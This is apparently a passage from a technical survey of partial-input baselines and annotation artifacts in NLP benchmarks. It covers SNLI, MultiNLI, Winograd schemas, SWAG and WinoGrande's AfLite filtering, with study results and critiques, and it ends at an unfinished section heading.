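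Srikanth and Rudinger illustrate the point with a thought experiment in which a person learns a task from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat to do well if the teacher removes the relevant context, but may learn the task properly if the teacher leaves it in.

To find out which of these happens with a neural network, they first compared confidence. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI twice, once with whole items and once with hypotheses only. They did the same for defeasible inference, except that the partial-input model saw only the update. In this task, the premise leaves the hypothesis open, and the model judges whether a further sentence, the update, makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if the premise is that a man is sitting in a dim restaurant and the hypothesis is that he is eating, the update "He is browsing a menu" weakens the hypothesis. All their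 defeasible test items were extensions of SNLI items.

The full-input models were more accurate, scoring 91% against 70% on SNLI and 82% against 65% on defeasible inference. Srikanth and Rudinger then adjusted the models so that their confidence roughly matched how often they were right, and compared the probability each model gave the correct label on each test item. The full-input model was usually more confident in the correct label, whereas the two probabilities would have been similar for most items if it were relying on the hypothesis alone.

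This is weak evidence on its own. A model that is right more often will, on average, put more probability on the right answer, and the extra confidence could have come from a word like "camera". Srikanth and Rudinger treat the result as a hint and then run a more direct test.

### Six hundred edited items

For that test they selected items that either the partial-input RoBERTa or a simple bag-of-words classifier had labeled correctly, since these looked easy to guess. They then rewrote the context to make a different label correct, without changing the target sentence. In one item, the premise changed from a girl who "looks at a restaurant building" to a girl enjoying food at her favorite restaurant, so the label for the hypothesis that she "debates eating at a certain restaurant" changed from neutral to contradiction. In a defeasible item, the update "Blackout curtains cover the windows"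 weakens the hypothesis that a concert is taking place at night. When the hypothesis is changed to say "during the day", the same update strengthens it.

One of the two researchers wrote the edits, and the other labelled the results without seeing the old or the new label. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for defeasible inference. The set has 300 items of each kind, with 50 SNLI items for every change from one label to another. The full-input RoBERTa, which had not trained on any edited items, got these shares of the SNLI items right:

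| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

On defeasible inference it scored 75% and 76% in the two directions. A model that ignored the context would have repeated its old answers and got almost everything wrong. The bag-of-words classifier came close to that, scoring 16% on the SNLI items and 24.3% on the others. Its scores are low partly because the researchers had favored items on which it agreed with the old label, but they also show that the edits had not introduced new giveaway words that such a classifier could use.

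Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but in one of the eight groups, the items that changed from neutral to entailment, RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time. With 50 items the standard error is about 7 points, so the difference between 76% and 78% could easily be chance, but the gap between 42% and the other groups is far too large for that. One explanation is that the model still relied on cues in the hypothesis. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI often contain added detail, and the detail is still there after the edit, although the premise now supports it. Another is that recognizing an entailment is harder when the premise has to support several details at once. We can't tell which explanation is right from the accuracy figures, because they don't include which wrong label the model chose.

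Accuracy over all 300 SNLI items is about 73%, with a margin of roughly 5 points either way. This is more than enough to reject the claim that this RoBERTa ignores the premise whenever the hypothesis gives the answer away, but not enough to support the title's claim that NLI models "don't" ignore context. The study tested one model on two datasets that both go back to the same photo captions, and that model failed on about a quarter of the edited items, compared with 9% of the ordinary SNLI test set. The results also can't be used to estimate how many ordinary SNLI answers come from cues, because the researchers chose the items for being suspicious. The paper's conclusion is more careful than its title. It calls partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" and claims only that the models use context in many cases.

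A larger set of edits gives less encouraging results. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to revise SNLI premises to fit a given new label, without unnecessary changes. Other workers checked the labels, and 800 revised pairs went into the test set. "Sleeping" was among the words the editors added most often when turning a contradiction into an entailment, presumably because so many of SNLI's contradiction hypotheses describe someone sleeping.

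BERT, fine-tuned on all of SNLI, scored 90.4% on the original versions and 54.3% on the revised premises. A hypothesis-only model fell from 69.0% to 15.4%, well below the 34.6% from always guessing the most common label, because it kept giving the same answers as before. BERT's 54.3% is about halfway between the hypothesis-only model's 15.4% and BERT's own 90.4% on the original versions, so BERT was using the premise, but not reliably.

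Not all of the lost accuracy is due to cues. Even a BERT fine-tuned on 3,300 revised-premise pairs got only 66.3% on others like them, so the revised items are harder or noisier than the originals. But BERT trained on half a million ordinary pairs scored 12 points lower still, which suggests that ordinary SNLI training makes a model rely less on the premise than it should, to some extent. The difference from Srikanth and Rudinger's 73% could come from the stronger model, the choice of items or the editing, since crowdworkers told to change as little as possible may well produce subtler premises than two researchers do.

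### Swapping in another item's premise

Editing by hand is slow and costly, which limits how many items researchers can test. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea. Their counterfactual attentiveness test works as follows for inference:

1. Give a trained model whole items, and keep those that it labels entailment or contradiction.
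2. Replace the premise of each with the premise of another item, drawn at random. Do this five times.
3. Count how often the model changes its answer.

The share of answers that change when the premise is replaced with a random one measures how much the model uses the premise. Two random sentences are almost always unrelated, so a model that uses both should switch to neutral. A model that relies on the hypothesis will give the same answer as before. In one MultiNLI example, a hypothesis about finding more information in a senior executive's plan is paired with a premise about who first settled the Ligurian coast.

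A simpler test is to delete the premise and see whether the model gives the same answer. Elazar and colleagues reject this because a model trained on pairs has never seen a missing premise, so its behaviour might reflect the strangeness of the input. *Don't Learn, Ground* keeps a premise but makes it uninformative, using "Something is happening" for every item in its test of RoBERTa.

Elazar and colleagues ran their test on ten datasets in four tasks: inference, paraphrase detection, reading comprehension and questions about images. For each task they fixed the answer that an unrelated pair should get, such as "not a paraphrase" or "no answer". They checked 50 swapped items per dataset by hand, and in 92% to 100% of them the model's old answer was no longer correct. But they dropped SNLI because only 70% of its swapped pairs were really neutral. Many of its captions are about a man or a woman,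 and SNLI's convention is to assume that both sentences describe the same person. Their test and the edit studies therefore have no inference data in common.

The table gives results for twelve fine-tuned text models, from BERT to Flan-T5, a model Google trained to follow instructions. QQP and PAWS are paraphrase datasets, and RTE is an older inference dataset. The partial-input column gives the best score any model reached when trained on only one of the two sentences. Attentiveness scores leave out models that had not learned the task.

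| Dataset | Commonest label (%) | Best partial-input score (%) | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 35.4 | 61.7 | 46.9 to 81.8 |
| QQP | 63.2 | 78.8 | 97.1 to 99.9 |
| RTE | 52.7 | 63.2 | 97.0 to 100 |
| WANLI | 48.3 | 55.7 | 97.8 to 99.8 |
| PAWS | 55.8 | 58.6 | 78.7 to 100 |

MultiNLI has the strongest cues, and models are least attentive on it. The lowest attentiveness score, 46.9%, came from a model that had barely learned the task, with 60.9% accuracy on whole items. But DeBERTa-large, which got 91.3% of whole items right, kept its answer for 31% of the swaps. In five of the six model families, the large version was more accurate but less attentive than the base version.

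On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, a model given only one of the questions scores 15 points above always guessing the most common label, yet models given both almost always detect a swap. Elazar and colleagues also cite the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0, with a question-only score of 98.5%, as a dataset with strong cues on which models still use the whole input. That score is misleading because the "question-only" model did receive a passage, a random one into which the researchers had inserted the answer, and the right answer probably stands out in a passage about something else. On VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about images, swapping the image changed only 65.1% of one model's answers, while swapping the question changed 89.6%. This fits the partial-input scores, since the questions alone predict the answers far better than the images do.

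PAWS is an exception. A single sentence there gives almost no information about the label, and RoBERTa-large with only one sentence scored exactly the same as always guessing the most common label. With both sentences, it still answered "paraphrase" to 21% of the swapped pairs, which no cue in a single sentence can explain. The sentences in each PAWS pair share nearly all their words, so the training data did not include unrelated pairs, and the model's answers to them may be arbitrary. The objection that Elazar and colleagues raise against deleting a premise therefore applies, in a weaker form, to swapping one.

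A low attentiveness score can therefore have more than one cause, and a model can score high without using the premise properly. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would score nearly perfectly, because random sentences share few. When they retrained T5-large on MultiNLI with swapped pairs added to the training data and labelled neutral, its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7% with no change in ordinary accuracy. The model may now weigh the premise properly, but it could equally have learned to answer neutral when the topics differ. That would not help with an item like the girl at the restaurant, whose old and new premises are about the same subject.

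Elazar and colleagues describe their conclusion as more nuanced than that of Srikanth and Rudinger, but the two studies' numbers hardly differ. RoBERTa-base changed its answer on 73.4% of MultiNLI swaps and was right on about 73% of Srikanth and Rudinger's edited SNLI items. Although these figures measure different things and agree partly by luck, in both cases a model trained on data full of cues responded to the premise about three times out of four.

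### More examples, less attention

Elazar and colleagues also tested models that learn from a few examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning. The most surprising result came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that they call GPT-3. On MultiNLI, more examples made it more accurate and less attentive:

| Labelled examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7 | 92.9 |
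| 3 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| 6 | 76.3 | 62.5 |
| 9 | 77.4 | 62.0 |

The last entry was 66.2% in another experiment, which doesn't change the conclusion. On RTE, the model's attentiveness stayed at 99.5% or more throughout. Flan-T5-XL, an open model, still had 98.6% attentiveness on MultiNLI with three examples in the prompt, so not all prompted models show the drop.

Elazar and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, meaning that the model had seen MultiNLI during training and memorized the labels. This would explain why it did well on the original pairs and badly on the swapped ones. It doesn't explain why attentiveness was 92.9% with no examples, since the model would have memorized the same labels. Another possible explanation is that the test counts only items the model labels something other than neutral. Without examples, GPT-3 may have answered neutral except in obvious cases,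 and examples with balanced labels may have made it answer neutral less often, even on unrelated pairs. The control experiment slightly supports this. With twelve examples, half of them neutral, attentiveness was 69.3%, about 3 points higher than with nine balanced ones. Adding swapped pairs to the prompt as examples raised attentiveness to 76.7% but lowered accuracy to 66.4%.

A different experiment on the same OpenAI model shows that a model's judgment of whether the hypothesis is true can take the place of the premise. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, took pairs of short statements about the same two names and replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one. For instance, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail that he is a politician from Texas. They also asked each model separately whether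 the hypothesis was true. When a model judged the hypothesis true, it was about twice as likely to answer that the random premise entailed it (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for the OpenAI model and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). A hand check found that 9.6% of the random premises did entail their hypotheses, so some of the answers counted as errors were correct.

The logic of these items doesn't depend on the names in them, but when McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with other well-known ones of the same type, the share of true entailments that the OpenAI model identified fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) works around the same bias by using premises that the model labels true. A hypothesis that follows from such a premise is usually one the model labels true as well, so memory and inference lead to the same answer.

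These models do ignore context at least some of the time, because of what they learned in pretraining and not because of the benchmark. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the benchmark's own items would mainly detect the habits of the dataset's writers, though McKenna and colleagues suspect that memory also contributed to the scores of the classifiers that Poliak and colleagues trained in 2018.

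They also found a bias toward frequent words. With the names masked, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly predict entailment when the hypothesis used more common words than the premise. This bias is harder to condemn because it is partly related to meaning. General words tend to be more frequent than specific ones, and entailment often runs from specific to general, as from "sprint" to "run", so a model that follows word frequency will often be right.

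## Word association in Winograd schemas and SWAG, 2011 to 2019

### The Google-proof requirement

Levesque and colleagues wanted every Winograd schema to be "Google-proof", so that text statistics would not favour either candidate answer. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" fails this requirement because, although both vehicles can go fast, "racecar" occurs with "fast" far more often than "school bus" does. They fixed the schema by replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. Another remedy was to use randomly chosen personal names, because no body of text links Joan to giving help more than it links Susan.

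The trophy sentence meets the requirement because either object can be too large. *Resolving Complex Cases of Definite Pronouns* (Rahman and Ng, 2012) includes the example "Lions eat zebras because they are predators", in which "they are predators" and the names of the two animals are enough to work out what "they" refers to.

Rahman and Ng had 30 students write 941 pairs of twin sentences, without requiring them to be Google-proof. Their program for resolving the pronouns relied partly on web searches. To decide whether a pronoun referred to lions or zebras, for example, it compared the number of results for "lions are predators" with the number for "zebras are predators", and it preferred a candidate whose count was at least 20% higher. Using only these counts, the program chose an answer for 40% of the test pronouns, and 82% of those answers were correct. The queries contained only a candidate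 and the words after the pronoun, so this was in effect an early local-context-only baseline. Rahman and Ng used the searches to give the program world knowledge, in which they included the fact that lions are predators, rather than to look for a flaw in their data.

Levesque and colleagues object that a program can choose between the candidates without considering the relationship the sentence expresses, as with the sentence about the pills. This doesn't require them to deny that the association is knowledge. Their requirement concerns how much of the sentence an answer depends on, so an item can fail it even if the association is true.

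The requirement that word association not give away a schema's answer is hard to check. *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* sometimes used Google's result counts to check doubtful items. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), co-written by two of the challenge's designers, calls this measure "much too simple". The requirement doesn't specify which body of text to use, and Google's results vary between users and over time. A giveaway can also be a whole phrase. In one schema, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and he "will be moving out of it on Thursday". In 2021 Google reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house".

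### Scoring the two readings

In 2018 language models replaced search engines as the tool for answering Winograd questions. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, substituted each candidate for the pronoun and used a language model to calculate which of the two sentences was more probable. Fourteen such models combined answered 63.7% of the 273 Winograd questions correctly, compared with 52.8% for the best earlier system. A year later Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, reached 70.7% with GPT-2, a larger model from OpenAI.

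Both teams scored the sentences in two ways. Write *a* for the words before the pronoun, *c* for the candidate and *b* for the words after it. The probability of the whole sentence is a product of three factors:

$$P(a, c, b) = P(a)\; P(c \mid a)\; P(b \mid a, c)$$

The first factor is the same for both candidates, so it can't affect the choice. Full scoring compares the whole product, which includes the probability of the candidate itself, so a model may choose the suitcase only because "trophy" is rare in its training text. Partial scoring drops the candidate's probability and compares only P(*b* | *a*, *c*), the probability of the rest of the sentence once the candidate is in place. It usually gives better results.

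Despite its name, partial scoring is not a partial-input baseline. For the trophy, the model calculates the probability of "is too big" given "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy". A local-context-only baseline would calculate it given only "the trophy". Partial scoring leaves the earlier words out of the score but still gives them to the model, so a good result doesn't show how much of the sentence the model needed.

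Trinh and Le argued that their models understood the context. For each word, they divided its probability given the right candidate by its probability given the wrong one. In 97 of 133 cases, the special word was among the two words with the highest ratio. But word association alone would produce the same pattern. In a sentence about whether lions or zebras are predators, the ratio would presumably peak at "predators" even if the model had ignored the first clause. Distinguishing understanding from association required sorting the items.

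### Thirty-seven associative items

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) checked Winograd schemas for word association by hand in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*. They showed three annotators the two candidates and only the clause that contains the pronoun. The annotators marked an item as associative if one candidate had a strong association with the clause and the other did not. In one associative item, a storm brings a tree down through the roof of a house, and the speaker now has to "get it repaired". The clause is associated with the roof because people repair roofs, not fallen trees. In a non-associative item, guests prefer one kind of cookie to another, and the clause "Next time, we should make more of them" fits both kinds.

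The annotators worked from the same fragment as a local-context-only baseline, a check that the makers of WinoGrande later automated. An item counted as associative only if all three annotators agreed that it was, which happened for 37 of the 273 items (13.5%). They disagreed on 42 others. *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) reports 236 items in the remaining group, which must therefore include the disputed ones. Some of these may contain weaker associations.

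| System (accuracy, %) | All 273 items | Associative (37) | Others (236) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le, one model | 54.6 | 73.0 | 51.7 |
| Trinh and Le, 10 models | 61.5 | 91.9 | 56.8 |
| Trinh and Le, 14 models | 63.7 | 83.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-2 774M, full scoring | 64.5 | 81.1 | 61.9 |
| GPT-2 774M, partial scoring | 69.2 | 91.9 | 65.7 |
| Knowledge Hunter | 57.1 | 50.0 | 58.3 |

With partial scoring, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 got 34 of the 37 associative items right, but only 155 of the other 236. This difference of 26 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few associative items.

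Two results count against the idea that associative items are just easier. Knowledge Hunter, a rule-based system that searches the web for evidence without using the candidates, did no better than chance on them. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) found in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* that people do slightly worse, or at least no better, on associative items than on the others. The advantage on these items seems limited to systems that learned which words go together.

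Trichelair and colleagues conclude that flaws in the experiments, including the associative items, explain most of the recent gains. Their figures support this better for the older models than for GPT-2. Random guessing would get about 136.5 of the 273 items right. The ten combined models got 168 right, 31.5 more than guessing would, and about half of those extra correct answers came from the 37 associative items. GPT-2 774M got 189 right with partial scoring, 52.5 more than guessing would, and only 30% of the extra came from associative items. It also scored 65.7% on the other items, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Disputed items and phrases that the annotators overlooked could explain some of that margin, but probably not all of it. Memorization is also an unlikely explanation, since Radford and colleagues found only one schema whose answer was revealed in GPT-2's training text.

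Further training on pronoun questions doesn't remove the difference. *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* fine-tuned BERT on such questions and found that it improved more on the associative items than on the others.

### Switching the candidates

A model may also favour one candidate for reasons unrelated to the clause, for instance because one name appeared more often in its training data. Trichelair and colleagues tested for this by swapping the two candidates. In one original item, Emma doesn't pass the ball to Janie although "she" saw that Janie was open, so "she" is Emma. After the swap, Janie has the ball and "she" is Janie. A model that follows the situation should change its answer, while one that picks "Emma" because of the name will not.

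Many sentences make no sense after the exchange. For example, a sentence about a man who has broken both ankles and walks with crutches becomes one about a man who has broken his crutches and walks with ankles. Three native speakers judged the switched sentences, leaving 131 items on which all three agreed. For these, Trichelair and colleagues report accuracy before and after the exchange, and a consistency score, the share of items on which the model changed its answer.

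High consistency doesn't mean a model is accurate. A program that always picks the candidate mentioned first changes its answer every time and so scores 100% on consistency, though its accuracy is only about 50%. Accuracy on the original items (*o*), accuracy on the switched items (*s*) and consistency (*k*) together give the share of items a model got right in both versions. With two candidates and a correct answer that flips, a model that keeps its answer is right exactly once, so this share is (*o* + *s* + *k* − 1) / 2. Random guessing gives 25%.

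| System (%) | Original | Switched | Consistency | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le, 10 models | 58.8 | 49.6 | 43.5 | 26.0 |
| Trinh and Le, 14 models | 63.4 | 53.4 | 44.3 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 117M, full scoring | 54.2 | 54.2 | 26.7 | 17.6 |
| GPT-2 117M, partial scoring | 59.5 | 52.7 | 48.9 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 774M, full scoring | 62.6 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-2 774M, partial scoring | 67.9 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 46.6 |

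By this measure, Trinh and Le's combined models hardly differ from guessing, since the standard error on 131 items is almost 4 points. GPT-2 774M with partial scoring clearly does better, but it still gets both versions right for fewer than half of the items.

With full scoring, the small GPT-2 kept the same candidate in 73% of the pairs, as one would expect if it often chose the more common name or noun because of that word's own probability. Partial scoring removes that factor, and consistency in the table rises from 26.7% to 48.9%.

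Switching the candidates and labeling items as associative complement each other. Switching can expose a preference for "Emma" that no reader of the clause would notice, but it doesn't work for the storm item, because the switched sentence would describe a roof falling through a tree.

### SWAG and its machine-written endings

In SWAG, a much larger commonsense benchmark, the clue to the right answer came from how the wrong answers were produced. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) made its 113,000 questions from pairs of consecutive captions from videos and films. Each question gives the first caption and the start of the second, followed by four possible endings. For example, after a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". One ending is normally the real one, and a language model wrote the other three.

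Zellers and colleagues knew that people who write false sentences leave cues, as SNLI's workers had, and they hoped that machine-written endings and a filter would avoid the problem. They called the procedure adversarial filtering:

1. A language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each caption.
2. The researchers split the questions at random into two parts and train a classifier on one part to tell real endings from generated ones.
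3. In the other part, they replace wrong endings that the classifier spots easily with generated ones that it finds more convincing.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random splits until the classifier does little better than guessing.

Crowdworkers then removed gibberish and wrong endings that were too plausible. The classifier combined four simple models. Three used only the second sentence, represented as a bag of words, as short word sequences, or as a sequence in which parts of speech replaced all but the 100 most common words. The fourth used sentence lengths and the probabilities a language model assigned to the text. The filter was largely a set of weak partial-input baselines, and its accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance.

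On the finished SWAG dataset, fastText scored 29.0% from the endings alone, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. It had scored 67% on SNLI from the hypotheses alone. But a stronger model, which used word representations from a pretrained language model, scored about 43% from the SWAG endings alone, and Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that "subtle artifacts still likely remain". The best model with the full question scored 59.2%, and people scored 88%.

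BERT appeared within months and came close to the human score. Trichelair and colleagues then removed the context and gave BERT only the four endings. It chose the right one 70.0% of the time, compared with 80.9% with the context. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, ran the same comparison with the large version of BERT and got 74.8% without the context and 86.7% with it. In both studies, the model without the context achieved about four fifths of the full model's gain over random guessing.

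In Trichelair and colleagues' test, adding the context removed more than a third of BERT's errors. So, as with the hypothesis-only scores on SNLI, the 70% score without context doesn't mean that BERT ignores the context when it has it. But because BERT can reach 70% without the context, its score of 80.9% on SWAG is poor evidence of commonsense reasoning about what happens next.

### Why the filter missed it

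Without the context, the task in SWAG is to pick the one human-written ending from a set that also has three machine-written ones. The machine was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads and writes text one word at a time. Trichelair and colleagues found repeated words and other telltale patterns in its endings even after the filtering. In one ending, for a caption about a woman drying a dog, the dog "tried to cut her face", and the rest of the sentence mentions trying and her face again. BERT didn't need much grammar to recognize the machine-written endings. In a test reported in HellaSwag, it still scored 60.4% with the context removed and the words within each ending shuffled.

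Some of this may be common sense. The filter targeted style, but Zellers and colleagues noted that some events are unlikely in any context, such as riding a horse using a hose. In another item, a man who has poured egg batter into a pan "stirs the dough into a kite". A model can reject that ending from the words "dough" and "kite" alone, in any order, so the shuffling test can't distinguish sensitivity to style from shallow knowledge of which things go together.

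The filter's first weakness is that its design makes a dataset hard only for the classifiers used for filtering, and BERT learned patterns that a bag of words could not represent.

In 2019 Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, still using endings written by the LSTM. BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75%, far above chance. The filter can only replace one generated ending with another, and the LSTM evidently hadn't written enough endings that could pass for human. When GPT, a better language model, wrote the endings for the same kind of captions, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. People also found these endings harder, choosing correctly only 60% of the time until further rounds of human checking removed the generated endings that sounded realistic. HellaSwag, the successor to SWAG, combines GPT's endings with BERT as the filter.

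## The local-context-only baseline of WinoGrande, 2019

WinoGrande could not make a question harder by generating new wrong endings, as HellaSwag could, because both candidate answers are already in the sentence. It instead collected far more sentences than it needed and discarded most of them in two rounds, first with human checkers and then with an algorithm. It ran the local-context-only baseline on the remaining items, so both rounds affect the baseline's score.

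The two rounds targeted different kinds of bias. The checkers were meant to catch language-based bias, a general association between words, such as lions with predators, that can give away the answer to a single item. The algorithm was meant to catch the patterns that remained in the collection as a whole. These include dataset-specific bias, a regularity peculiar to one collection, often left by writers who unknowingly reuse the same trick.

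### Writing and checking the twins

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the sentences in twin pairs. People without linguistics training find this hard and tend to write pairs that resemble one another. To vary the topics, Sakaguchi and colleagues gave each worker a random article from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides. The worker picked a word from the article and used it in both twins. Sentences had to be 15 to 30 words long, and twins had to share at least 70% of their words. Some pairs were about two people of the same gender and others about two objects. The workers wrote 77,000 questions, each with a blank where an original Winograd schema has a pronoun.

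Three other workers then checked every question. A question was kept only if most of them chose the intended answer, if they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and if it could not be answered by word association from the text near the blank alone. The last rule excludes questions such as one with the text "because it was going so fast" and the candidates "race car" and "school bus". About 53,000 questions (68%) passed.

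The last rule is a local-context-only test done by people instead of a model, similar to the one Trichelair and colleagues' annotators applied to the original schemas. Any local association that a model finds in WinoGrande is therefore one that the checkers missed. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes these measures as an attempt to rule out cues within single items, and adds that such checks are often not enough because models pick up patterns across the whole dataset.

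### How AfLite chooses what to delete

AfLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deals with the remaining patterns. SWAG's filter trained a new classifier in every round and replaced the endings that it found easy. AfLite fine-tunes a large model only once, and it deletes items instead of rewriting them. On WinoGrande it worked as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the valid questions (5,000 for training and 1,000 for validation), then discard those questions.
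2. Use this RoBERTa to convert each of the other 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole item inside the model.
3. Draw 10,000 items at random, train a simple linear classifier (a logistic regression) to predict their answers from their embeddings, and have it answer all the other items. Do this 64 times with new draws.
4. Score each item by the share of correct answers among the classifiers that did not train on it.
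5. Delete the 500 items with the highest scores, leaving out any that score below 0.75.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on what is left. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 items or when no more than 10,000 remain.

In the first round, each classifier trains on 10,000 of the 47,000 items and answers the other 37,000, so an average item gets answers from about 50 of the 64 classifiers. If 41 of those 50 are right, the item scores 41 / 50 = 0.82 and AfLite may delete it. If 36 are right, it scores 0.72 and stays. An item that scores 0.82 also stays for that round if 500 others score higher. It may never be deleted, because each round of deletions leaves the next round's classifiers with fewer examples of the pattern that made the item easy.

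AfLite kept 12,282 items after about 70 rounds of 500 deletions, which required more than 4,000 small classifiers. The remaining items still outnumbered the 10,000 used to train each classifier, so the filter must have stopped because fewer than 500 items reached the threshold. By then each classifier trained on most of the remaining data, so an average item got only about a dozen predictions, and its score was much less precise than in the first round.

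Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, explain what this procedure approximates. Let *S* be a set of items and *T* a random part of it of fixed size. Train a classifier on the rest of *S* and measure its accuracy on *T*. They call the expected value of that accuracy the representation bias of *S*, and they show that it can be rewritten as an average over single items:

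$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\text{accuracy on } T\big] = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} s(i)$$

*s*(*i*) is the expected score of item *i*, which AfLite estimates in step 4. The ideal filter would find the subset of a given size with the smallest *R*, but there are far too many subsets to try. Deleting the highest-scoring items immediately lowers the average. The remaining scores then change because the next classifiers have different training data, so AfLite works in small steps. Le Bras and colleagues compared it with using a single model to delete all the easiest items in one go. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the resulting version of SNLI and 62.6% on an AfLite-filtered version of the same size.

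WinoGrande also tested AfLite on artificial data with a known shortcut. The data consisted of points in concentric circles, and each point's label was the circle it belonged to. A linear classifier can't separate the circles, but a non-linear one can. For 75% of the points, the paper then added features that revealed the label. After AfLite removed many of those points, the task was again hard for the linear classifier but still solvable for the non-linear one.

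That experiment works because the shortcut was linear and the real task was not, which may not hold for language. The output layer of a fine-tuned RoBERTa is a linear classifier over an embedding, so anything the model has learned to do well, whether by understanding or by a shortcut, should be easy for a linear classifier to detect. AfLite therefore deletes the items that a RoBERTa trained on 5,000 examples can already answer, whatever the reason. Le Bras and colleagues concede that such a filter may remove items that are simply easy.

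Sakaguchi and colleagues judged the filter by how much the embeddings of items whose answer is the first option overlapped with those of items whose answer is the second. They measured the difference between the two groups, with 0 meaning identical. The full collection scored 2.53, a random subset scored 2.51, and a subset chosen with the word statistics that Gururangan and colleagues had used on SNLI scored 2.42. The AfLite subset scored 0.12. This confirms that the algorithm worked as designed, but AfLite used the same embeddings for filtering, so the score is not independent evidence that the dataset is free of shortcuts.

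### What the local model receives

The full models and the local-context-only models use the same input format. For the trophy sentence, a full model receives "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the", followed by one candidate, a separator marker, and the words "is too large". It scores the sentence once with "trophy" and once with "suitcase", and answers with the higher-scoring candidate.

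For the local model, Sakaguchi and colleagues cut this input down to a window that starts two words before the blank and runs to the end of the sentence. The trophy item becomes "because the trophy", the separating marker, and "is too large", with a second version that replaces "trophy" with "suitcase". They trained and tested BERT and RoBERTa on these windows, as in other partial-input baselines. They did this "to check if the dataset can be solved by language-based bias", and they call the test "analogous to the hypothesis-only baseline in NLI".

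The model's input is the candidate, the two words before it and everything after it, which usually includes the special word. The input omits the earlier clause, so it doesn't show what happened to either candidate or which of them came first. This window is therefore well suited to catching cases like "the race car was going so fast", but useless for three other kinds of item.

Some WinoGrande items are about people. In one, Sarah accuses Katrina of cheating by looking at her cards because ___ "kept losing the game". The local model has to choose between Sarah losing and Katrina losing, and the names give no clue to the answer. It will get about half of such items right, whatever habits the writers had. If half the test items have personal names as candidates, a local score of 52% overall would correspond to about 54% on the items about objects, the only ones where a word association with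 the candidate could help. Reporting the two groups separately would have made the test more sensitive, but Sakaguchi and colleagues give a single figure.

In other items the special word comes before the window. Kocijan and colleagues cite a schema about a sack of potatoes placed above a bag of flour, or below it in the twin, "so it had to be moved first". The window would begin just before "it", so the twins would produce identical fragments with opposite answers, which no model can tell apart.

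The last kind has a cue that connects the two clauses. AfLite's examples show that WinoGrande's writers left many such cues, and the local context window leaves them out.

### The scores

The final version of the paper gives these results on the 1,767 test items:

| Test accuracy (%) | Window only | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51.9 | 64.9 |
| RoBERTa | 50.0 | 79.1 |
| People (majority of three) | – | 94.0 |

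BERT scored 52.5% and RoBERTa 52.1% on the 1,267 development items when given only the local context. Sakaguchi and colleagues conclude that local context is not enough to answer most of the filtered items.

BERT's 51.9% has a standard error of 1.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals reach up to about 54% for BERT and 52% for RoBERTa. A model that solved a share *f* of the items from the window and guessed on the rest would score 0.5 + 0.5*f*, so 54% corresponds to an *f* of 8% and 52% to an *f* of 4%. These models could therefore solve at most about one item in twelve from the window alone.

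Trichelair and colleagues' annotators marked 13.5% of the original Winograd items as associative. A local model that solved exactly those items and guessed on the rest would score about 57%. By this comparison, the filtered WinoGrande has fewer local cues to the answer than the original expert-written schemas. But the comparison is between people's judgments and a model's score, and Sakaguchi and colleagues did not run the local baseline on the original schemas. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar, Zhang and colleagues later took a RoBERTa trained on whole WinoGrande sentences and gave it only the part of each original schema that contains the pronoun. It scored 64.9%.

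### A higher score in the first version

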